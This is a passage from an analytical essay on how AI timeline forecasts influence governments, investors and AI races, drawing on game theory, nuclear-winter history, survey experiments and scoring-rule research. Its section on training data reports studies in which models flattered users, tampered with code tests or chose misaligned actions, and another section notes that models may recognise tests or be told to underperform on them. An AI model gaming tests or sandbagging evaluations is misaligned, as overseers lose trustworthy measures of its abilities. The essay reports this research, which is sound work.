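Amodei has been more cautious, even though he expects powerful AI very soon. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from early 2026, he was asked whether Anthropic was buying too little computing power for a company with such short timelines. He answered that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, to roughly $10 billion in 2025, but that a company could go bankrupt by assuming this would continue. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2027 at that rate but only $250 billion if it grew fivefold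 a year, and a company that had ordered computing power in expectation of $1 trillion could not pay for it.

Two executives who both take short timelines seriously can spend very differently. Meta's huge advertising business could absorb the losses from a mistake, while Anthropic has no such business. A joint forecast that moved everybody's expected date by a year would therefore change Meta's plans more easily than Anthropic's, regardless of what either company believed.

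Revenue also affects forecasts. Lifland told AXRP that the reported revenue growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was one reason he might shorten his timelines. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the better predictive signals because investors are risking their own money. But if investors rely on forecasters' timelines, and forecasters then treat the investment as evidence, both could become more confident without learning anything new about the technology. A panel preparing a joint forecast would need to ask what persuaded the investors.

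### What happens when people read a prediction

Survey experiments can separate a forecast's effect from other causes, because researchers choose at random who sees which forecast. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many jobs by 2026, others read 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to AI, but did little to change when they expected the losses to come or how much they supported policies such as retraining and a basic income.

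Reading one short text is a weak treatment, and the participants were members of the public who don't set AI policy. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people who find a forecast alarming will want a different policy.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found a larger effect when the prediction was about the reader's own behaviour. They ran four studies with 1,305 people, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants may take both Box A and Box B or only Box B, and are told that an AI has already predicted their choice. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and is otherwise empty. The contents are fixed before participants choose, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more.

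Many people took only Box B anyway. The table gives the share who did so in the first three studies. The third used everyday situations, such as a job interview, instead of boxes.

| Study | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| 2 (601 people) | 15.3% | 42.0% after a chat with the AI, 45.0% without one | – |
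| 3 (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, a supposed AI prediction multiplied people's odds of giving up a guaranteed dollar by 3.39, although no AI was making predictions. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, so ignorance about AI does not explain the result.

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, which left Box B empty. Anyone who took only Box B got nothing and proved the prediction wrong. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the 15.3% who did so with a random device in the second study. They were apparently still choosing as if the AI would predict their choice correctly, despite its earlier failures.

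The accuracy of the AI's predictions also rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although the AI never changed its predictions. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could explain at least part of the rise, since someone who keeps finding Box B empty has a good reason to take both boxes.

In the third study, human experts' predictions changed more choices than the AI's did. This matters for a joint forecast because experts would make it, although a government deciding whether to license AI projects is in a very different position from someone choosing between boxes for a dollar.

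### Forecasts in the training data

Forecasts can also reach the AI systems they describe. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including stories and arguments about AI that deceives people and seizes power. A model might learn from such text that AI behaves this way.

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that replies in German, without including any German replies. When they later prompted a model as that chatbot, it could answer in German, but only if the training text had included many paraphrases of the description.

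Researchers at Anthropic did a similar experiment with misbehaviour in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. The researchers wrote one set of documents in which Claude often does this and another in which it never does, and neither set included examples to copy. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Later training of the kind developers give commercial models removed the tampering, though some milder effects remained.

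Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea from the start of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

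Warnings about AI could therefore make AI somewhat more dangerous, even if every human reader responds as intended. The effect of any single forecast is probably tiny, because *AI 2027* makes up very little of a training set of trillions of words, whereas these researchers added large numbers of documents on one theme. Developers can also filter out the worst material or add better examples, so this risk is a weak reason not to publish a warning. It is an even weaker reason not to publish a joint forecast made up mainly of dates and measurements, which would give a model few examples of AI behaving badly.

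### How far apart the forecasts are

Anyone who wants to follow forecasters must first choose which ones. The table lists the AI Futures Project's dates alongside those of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
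| Lifland, of the AI Futures Project | Earlier in 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Median of about 2035 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |

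The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat the top experts about twenty years before the panel expected it to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Beating the top experts ought to be harder, so the definitions do not explain the gap. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much, while the panel assumed that the milestone would arrive this century.

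Newer evidence explains some of the difference, since the panel answered before METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland's dates also changed a lot during the year. But his previous median of 2035 was already 12 to 15 years earlier than the panel's, when both had roughly the same information. An American official and a Chinese official could each cite respectable forecasters and still be planning for different decades.

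### Separating a forecast from AI progress

Researchers cannot randomly assign forecasts to governments, but they can compare the timing of forecasts and reactions. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. Researchers could apply the same method to days when a forecast was published but no model was released. If markets moved on those days, the forecast would be a likely cause.

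It would not always be possible to measure a forecast's effect on share prices. *AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and American shares fell by almost 5% that day. Any effect the scenario had on markets would be impossible to separate from the effect of the tariffs.

Corrections might be more informative, because they can change a forecast when the technology has not changed. After critics found problems in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the team adjusted it. Over the following year, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, for this and other reasons. A reader who had sped up because of the first forecast should have eased off a little after the second. No public case shows anyone doing so, which suggests either that the original forecast had little influence or that far fewer people heard about the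 correction.

The best evidence of how governments respond to forecasts would be their own written statements, made before a forecast appeared, of what they would do if it gave an early date or a late one. These would be most valuable from governments that cannot see inside the leading companies. Amodei can watch AI doing Anthropic's research, and Burnham can telephone him, but officials in Beijing have to rely much more on what Americans publish. Forecasts may therefore have their largest effect in China, where there is the least evidence of how anyone has responded.

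## Whether a shared forecast favours restraint or racing

Two governments could believe the same forecast, know that they both believe it, and respond by racing harder. Many AI forecasts give their readers a reason to hurry because they describe an advantage for whoever finishes first, whereas the prediction of nuclear winter gave any leader who believed it a reason not to attack.

### An attack that needs no reply

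Under ordinary nuclear deterrence, a government holds back because it expects retaliation, but it may strike if it thinks it can destroy the other side's missiles first or frighten its leaders into surrender. Sagan argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that nuclear winter removed the benefit of striking first. In 1983 the United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each missile and would also have to hit airfields and command posts, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. Sagan's rough threshold for a climatic catastrophe was 500 to 2,000 warheads. The cold and dark would therefore reach the attacker's own country even if the other side did not retaliate.

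In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argued that this would still be true of the smaller arsenals that the United States and Russia planned to keep under the New START treaty. They also reported that if India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities, farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20% for four years and by 10% for a decade.

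A leader who accepts such a finding has a reason for restraint without having to guess the enemy's intentions. To feel safer from the enemy, the leader also needs to know that the enemy has heard about the finding. Sagan compared nuclear winter to a doomsday machine, which cannot deter anyone who does not know it exists.

The incentive disappears if the smoke does not rise high enough. Ross reports that scientists at the weapons laboratories doubt it would. The smaller, more accurate warheads that hawks favoured could also weaken the incentive. Sagan worried about versions of one to ten kilotons that burrow into the ground before exploding. Several thousand of them might destroy an enemy's missiles without causing a nuclear winter, so a country that built them would appear to be preparing a first strike.

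In *Some policy implications of nuclear winter*, Gertler (1985) thought the United States might rely more on advanced conventional weapons and intervene more often abroad to keep the peace between nuclear-armed countries. Gertler added that its European allies would have another reason to doubt its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, since using those weapons might ruin the United States too.

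### A race with a chance of disaster

The first country to build AI far beyond its rival's might gain a lasting military and economic lead. It might also lose control of that AI, with terrible results for both countries. An invented game shows how the prospect of a lead encourages racing while the risk of losing control encourages restraint.

Countries A and B each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gains 3. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 2. If at least one races, there is also a chance *d* of a disaster that lowers each country's result by 10. The table gives A's average result.

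| What the countries do | No risk of disaster | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −1 |

If the risk *d* is 10%, A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. At 30%, A does better by holding back if B does, because holding back gives A 3 and racing gives 2. The change comes at *d* = 0.2, where racing alone gives 5 − 10*d* = 3.

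But even at 30%, A should race if B races. If A held back, the disaster could still happen, and A would only lose the gains from racing, ending with −3 instead of −1. A shared belief in high risk therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The higher the risk *d*, the less A needs to trust B before holding back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A should do the same when *q* is above 0.2/*d*. A therefore needs to be at least 67% confident in B when the risk is 30%, but only 40% confident when it is 50%. A joint forecast that convinced both sides of a higher risk would make restraint easier. Both would have to be convinced, because if A puts the risk at 30% and B puts it at 10%, B will race, and A will race too if it knows what B thinks.

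Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble with a game like the 30% one, in which each wants to hold back if the other will, because they could simply talk. In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann used a similar game to identify a problem with relying on talk. A country that secretly intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, since it then gets 2 instead of −1. It would promise restraint whether it planned to hold back or race, so its rival learns nothing from the promise.

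The game would resemble nuclear winter more closely if a second racer added a lot of danger. Suppose the risk is 25% with one racer and 50% with two. If B holds back, A gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −2.5 by holding back. Holding back is therefore better whatever the other country does. For a forecast to have this effect, both sides would have to believe that a single racer creates a risk above 20% and that a second racer adds more than 20 percentage points to it.

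Forecasts that make AI sound more dangerous often make it sound more powerful too. If the lone racer's gain rises from 5 to 8, restraint is the best reply to restraint only when the risk exceeds 50%. If a forecast persuaded both governments to raise their estimates of the risk from 10% to 40% and of the lone racer's gain from 5 to 8, they would still race.

### When an accurate forecast leads to war

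A government can also learn from a forecast that its rival will soon be much stronger. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states know exactly how power will shift, and they fight "despite (and in fact partially because of)" their agreement about it.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 a year. A has a 40% chance of winning a war now and will have an 80% chance from next year on. A war would destroy a fifth of the value for good, leaving 80 a year for the winner. If B attacks now, it can expect 60% of 80, or 48 a year. If B waits, it can keep the full 100 this year, but after that A will accept no less than the 64 a year it could expect from a war, which would leave B with 36. After five years at 36, B would have received less in total than it could have expected from attacking.

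Both would prefer to split the value equally forever, since 50 a year is more than either could expect from a war now. But A cannot bind itself to accept 50 next year, when it will be able to demand 64. This is a commitment problem, and sharing information does not solve it. If B had wrongly expected A's chances to stay at 40%, B would have conceded 32 a year and had no reason to attack.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains several kinds of war by the same mechanism. The shift in power has to be large and fast compared with what fighting would destroy. If war destroys a share *k* of the value and A's chance of winning will rise by Δ in the next period, a patient B attacks when Δ(1 − *k*) is greater than *k*. With *k* at one-fifth, A's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for B to attack. If it rose from 40% to 50%, B could keep 60 a year afterwards and would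 not attack.

The speed of the shift matters because B benefits from peace until it happens. If A's rise to 80% were twenty years away, B could keep at least 68 a year until then, 20 more than a war would bring. After the shift, B would have to receive 36 a year for more than thirty years to lose what it had gained by waiting. Two governments might therefore stay at peace if they accepted a forecast of slow progress, but fight if they accepted an equally accurate forecast of a sudden leap.

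*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligence. A threatened government might also choose something less destructive than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected states to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, for example by hacking its data centres. In Powell's formula, if conflict destroyed only 5% of the value, a rise of little more than 5 percentage points in A's chances would be enough to provoke it. This calculation overstates the appeal of sabotage, which usually delays a rival without settling the dispute. But it shows why a forecast could provoke hostile acts well short of war.

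Past wars offer some support. German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they feared the growth of Russia's army, though Fearon regards this fear as one cause among several. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. Powell describes how the British government in the 1930s was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It became more willing to fight as it learned that no acceptable concession would be enough.

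A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes they did so. A country about to pull ahead in AI might similarly share access to its systems or limit its own computing power. A good forecast could help the two governments work out how much that country would have to give up, though it would still have to keep the bargain after its lead had grown.

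### Too much weight on what everyone has read

A public forecast may also influence its readers more than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right about some unknown quantity and also want to act as others do. Everyone sees the same public estimate, *y*, and each person has a private estimate, *x*. The precision of each is one divided by its variance, so a noisier estimate has lower precision. If α is the precision of the public estimate, β that of the private one, and *r* the importance of matching others, on a scale from 0 to 1, each person's best action is

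(α*y* + β(1 − *r*)*x*) / (α + β(1 − *r*))

When *r* is zero, people weight the two estimates by their precision. As *r* rises, they give less weight to their private estimate, *x*. This is rational because other people have seen *y* but not *x*, which makes *y* a better guide to what they will do.

Suppose experts at each of many AI companies estimate when a milestone will arrive, with a typical error of two years. A public forecast has a typical error of four years. The forecast puts the milestone 5 years away, while one company's experts put it 10 years away. If that company cared only about being right, it would give the forecast a quarter as much weight as its own experts' estimate and plan for 9 years. If it instead gave a weight of 0.75 to matching the other companies' plans and 0.25 to being right, it would plan for 7.5 years.

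With no public forecast, the companies' plans would have a typical error of 2 years. If they used the forecast only to improve their own estimates, the error would fall to about 1.8. Because they also want to match each other, it rises to about 2.2. Compared with having no forecast, the public forecast halves the typical gap between any two companies' plans but makes the plans less accurate on average. Similarly, a joint forecast might lead two governments that were afraid of falling behind to converge on a date that was too early, and both would then race to meet it.

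Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model favours transparency. The algebra gives him considerable support. Whatever the value of *r*, making an existing public forecast slightly more precise can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the forecast. In the example, private information is only four times as precise, so improving the forecast would help. The companies would be better off with the forecast than without it once its typical error fell below about 2.8 years. Morris and Shin's result therefore gives little reason to withhold a forecast unless it is a poor one.

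*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds that when people want to match others, they respond more strongly to public information and their combined behaviour becomes more volatile. If AI rivals want to match each other, each revision of a joint forecast could lead both sides to change their plans substantially. Morris and Shin show that people who want to differ from others can instead give too much weight to their private information. A government might do this if it expected to gain most by working on whatever its rival neglected.

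### A clear limit and a vague one

The racing game assumes that both countries know the risk. In practice they might agree that AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability without knowing which level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this sort of uncertainty matters.

In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and up to ten more for €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

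When the students knew both the threshold, 150, and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, every group suffered the loss, whether or not its size was known. Those groups proposed more chips, about 166 on average, but bought fewer than 80.

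The prices explain why. If a group is about to fall a few chips short of the 150 it needs, a student who buys the rest saves €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, which is far less than the €1 a chip costs once the cheap ones are gone. The whole group gains €2, so each student would rather someone else bought the chip.

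By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95). *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reported results for five ranges.

| Possible thresholds | Results in ten groups | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
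| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four made sure of avoiding disaster, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None had any chance | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None had any chance | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation held when the range was 10 chips but broke down when it was 20, as the theory predicted. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same sessions and probably should not count as separate confirmation.

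Later experiments are less clear-cut. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds. Those who knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens gave about as much as those who knew it was 100. When the average threshold was 150 tokens, uncertainty did reduce contributions. In an earlier experiment, the same team warned some groups halfway through that the threshold lay within a narrower range. They report that cutting the uncertainty by 70% had no effect, while cutting it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

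Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe" when the threshold is known and the cost of avoiding it is low enough. AI experts are a long way from offering governments such a threshold, because they do not know how capable an AI can become before its developers lose control, or whether one level would apply to every system. The experiments also leave out rivalry, an important part of an AI race. A student who bought extra chips lost a few euros, but a government that holds back may also lose ground to a rival.

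Uncertainty about a threshold matters less when an action would exceed even the highest estimate. Sagan put the threshold for nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and a first strike needed at least 2,200. Leaders who accepted those figures could conclude that a first strike would cross the threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. AI experts could look for a similar case, such as a use of AI that even the most optimistic of them considered too dangerous. Rivals might agree to avoid that use while still disagreeing about less extreme ones.

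### Whether to call it a race

In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted the remark in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) and argued that such talk is harmful even if nobody is racing yet. Societies need long and open discussion to decide how AI can benefit most people, and fear of a rival's victory tends to cut that discussion short. Talk of a winner-takes-all contest can also start one, because rivals hear it too. A real race would make conflict more likely and tempt developers to neglect safety. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to describe AI as a shared effort to solve common problems.

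Leopold Aschenbrenner took nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness*. He thought that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that China could still win, so Americans needed to hear this plainly and protect their lead. He thought avoiding the word "race" would not stop a rival that was already racing. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use some of it for slower, more careful work.

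Aschenbrenner's argument about safety changes the racing game. If a lone racer with a comfortable lead faces a 10% risk of disaster and two close competitors face 40%, racing alone is worth 4, more than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each country would therefore prefer to be the only racer, but would hold back if it were sure the other would race, because holding back is then worth −1 and racing −2. His forecast gives the Americans and Chinese who accept it the same reason to build a lead, and a lead makes AI safer only if one side gives up.

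The two views also differ on whether there is a race to warn about. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. If he was right, an American warning about such a race could prompt China to start racing.

There are historical cases on both sides. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The danger was real enough to justify the warning, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it because its original purpose no longer applied.

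In the late 1950s American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap", a forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, and the true figure was about four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders had known they were behind, but Nikita Khrushchev had boasted of producing missiles like sausages. An honest joint count would have removed the American fear but also exposed the Soviet bluff, so Khrushchev had good reason not to take part.

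## Whether rival states could produce a forecast together and trust it

American satellites could photograph Khrushchev's missiles, but most of the data that a joint AI forecast needs are inside companies, and neither government has all of its own side's figures.

### What the companies know

Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share, and developers design most of the safety tests.

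The most useful figure would be the share of a company's AI research that AI does. Sarma and colleagues consider this the best early sign of a sudden jump in ability. But a company that was the only one to publish its figure might help its competitors or attract regulators, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Sarma and colleagues suggest an industry agreement or government-arranged information-sharing.

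That might work within one country. An American company would be much less willing to send the same figures to Beijing, and export rules could restrict such sharing. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, although the ministries say normal international exchanges would continue. On the American side, some experts argue that export controls have already made it harder to work with China on AI governance, according to The Wire China.

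### Signing one forecast and planning on another

Even with good data, a government might not want its rival to have an accurate forecast. Suppose the risk of disaster in the earlier racing game was really 10%. A would gain if B thought it was 30% and held back. But B would hold back only if it was fairly sure that A would too, so A would have to appear to believe the higher figure. Signing a joint forecast of 30% would be a good way to do that. A could then race, based on its private estimate of 10%, and get a payoff of 4 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

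B can work this out, so it has reason to distrust any forecast A helped to write that would slow B down. Some Soviet scientists set a precedent by calling nuclear winter certain in public while admitting their doubts in private.

Forecasts can also be distorted in the other direction. The Wire China describes American companies warning of Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation, so these companies benefit from forecasts that China is close behind. A Chinese reader who suspects an American forecast is biased therefore can't correct it by adding or subtracting a few years, because the direction of the error depends on who influenced the forecast.

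Experts may hold back for the simpler reason that the other side could learn about their country's capabilities from what they say. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that former American officials value AI safety talks partly for what they show about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese experts who read this may share less.

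### Tests that both sides can repeat

A government doesn't have to take a rival's measurement on trust if it can repeat the measurement, but nobody can check a forecast for 2029 until that year. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a Chinese team reports that one of these models completes 60% of a set of tasks, an American team can try the same tasks on the same model that week.

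Testing is probably the best answer to distrust, but it works least well for the models that matter most. Outsiders can test a closed model only if its owner lets them, and they may not know that an unreleased one exists. The United Nations panel also warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that people could instruct a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A state could do this to make its model look weaker to a rival.

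Developers might also train their models on the questions in a shared test. To make cheating harder, each side could write half the tasks and keep them secret until the day of the test. Each would publish a digital fingerprint of its half beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the tasks. These steps would not reveal a hidden model.

### Rewarding honest forecasters

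Independent experts also need a reason to report what they really think. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state their true beliefs. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster publishes a probability *p* and the true chance is *q*, the average penalty is

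(*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster normally controls only *p*, and does best by setting it equal to *q*.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what happens when *q* depends on *p*. The second part of the penalty then matters, because the forecaster can reduce it by making the event more predictable.

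Suppose the chance that an AI milestone arrives within three years is 42%, plus 0.3 points for every percentage point in the published forecast. The honest forecast is 60%, because publishing it makes the true chance 60%, and its average penalty is 0.240. A forecast of 67.5% makes the true chance about 62% and has an average penalty of only 0.238. The forecaster therefore gets a better score by exaggerating by about five points, which also slightly speeds up AI. If the chance were instead 30% plus half a point for every published point, the honest forecast would still be 60%, but the forecaster would score best by announcing that the milestone was certain, which would raise the true chance to 80%.

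Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the harm this effect can do with an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would be accurate once published. But under the squared penalty, the AI scores best by predicting a run with certainty, which raises the chance of one to 94.6%. Publishing the 10% forecast would probably have saved the bank.

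Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never exactly honest when a forecast can affect the outcome. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that bring it as close to honesty as they like, if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. They prove that this is impossible for three or more outcomes. A panel could therefore use such a rule to forecast whether a milestone will arrive before 2030, but not to divide the probability between "by 2028", "2029 to 2032" and "later".

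The possible error is also smaller when the forecast has less influence. Ordinary scoring should work fairly well for forecasts of next quarter's test scores, since few governments would change their plans because of one. It is least reliable for forecasts of the dramatic milestones that governments care about most.

### Forecasts about policies nobody chose

Making a separate conditional forecast for each policy removes much of this influence, but the forecaster can still affect which policy the government chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2010.

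In an AI version, two governments want to avoid a serious accident and must choose between a limit on computing power and a waiting period for new models. The true chance of avoiding an accident is 50% with the limit and 25% with the waiting period. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The score is at most zero, and higher is better.

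An honest forecaster leads the governments to choose the limit, and scores −0.69 on average. A forecaster who claims that the limit has only a 20% chance of success leads them to choose the waiting period. The forecaster then gives an honest 25% forecast for the waiting period and gets a better average score, −0.56, because the result is easier to predict. The governments have adopted the worse policy, and because they never try the limit, nobody finds out that the 20% was false. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably prevent this when a decision-maker relies on a single forecaster and always chooses the option with the best forecast.

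In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed solving this problem by choosing the policy partly at random. The governments could adopt the better-looking policy with 90% probability and the other with 10%, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability they had assigned to the policy they adopted. The forecaster's average score would then be the sum of its scores for the two policies, regardless of which looks better, so it would gain nothing by steering the choice.

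Hudson's remedy is to make two forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the governments use the more favourable forecast for each policy. If one forecaster dishonestly gives the limit 20% and its honest competitor gives it 50%, the governments still adopt the limit and the dishonest forecaster loses points. Neither forecaster gains by steering the governments towards a more predictable policy, because that would raise both their scores.

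| How the governments reward forecasters | Average score for honesty | Average score for claiming 20% for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster, and the better-looking policy always wins | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| One forecaster, and the other policy wins 10% of the time | −1.26 | −1.48 |
| Two competing forecasters, one of them honest | 0 | −0.22 |

Lying is advantageous only in the first row. The random method would be hard to use between states, because it requires both governments to state exact odds in advance and sometimes adopt a policy they think is worse. Neither government would choose at random whether to stop training its most advanced AI. They might accept the method for small, reversible choices, such as which new models get a 14-day wait and which get a 60-day wait.

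An American team and a Chinese team would be natural competitors under Hudson's method, but the proof that it avoids bad policies assumes that forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. A national team might accept a slightly lower score to get the policy its government wanted. Hudson also assumes a single decision-maker with clear preferences, whereas two rivals may disagree about which result is best. The method looks more promising within each country, where a government could hire two independent teams to compete and then compare its findings with its rival's.

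### What international reports do with forecasts

Two international groups already assess AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the first, which produces an assessment that world leaders requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. He also co-chairs the second, a United Nations panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the first, uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. By 2030, AI progress may have stalled, slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated. In the third scenario, AI can do many professional computer-based tasks that take a person a month, and in the fourth it matches or surpasses people at mental work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and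 do not say which is most likely.

The scenarios also mix human choices with technical limits. Progress could stall because larger training runs stop helping or because investors pull out, so a government can't use the scenarios to work out how restricting investment would affect progress.

The report includes some estimates from other studies. In one pilot, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years of progress in two years. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report also gives an estimate of 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

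The United Nations panel's July report is more cautious. It describes short-, medium- and long-term stages of AI progress, from early agents to self-improving systems, but gives no dates or probabilities.

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Extrapolates some trends to 2027 and 2030 | Gives none for its stages of progress |
| Probabilities | Quotes a few from surveys | Gives none for its stages of progress |
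| Disagreement | Often writes that "experts disagree" and summarises each side | Reports "broad consensus" and lists gaps in the evidence |
| Links to the two rivals | Lists China, but not the United States, among countries that nominated advisers | Has two members from each, serving as individuals |

Neither way of recording disagreement would let Washington learn what Chinese experts think, or Beijing learn what American experts think. A reader of the February report learns that some experts expect a plateau and others an acceleration, but not how many hold each view or where they work. The United Nations panel states that no member has to endorse every point. This makes agreement easier to reach, but a government cannot tell which findings its rival's scientists doubted. The panel's rules also exclude military uses of AI, which are among the subjects rivals most want to know about.

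Two governments could agree on exactly how AI would advance and still expect very different economic effects. The July report cites a survey in which economists expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario.

### What American and Chinese experts do together

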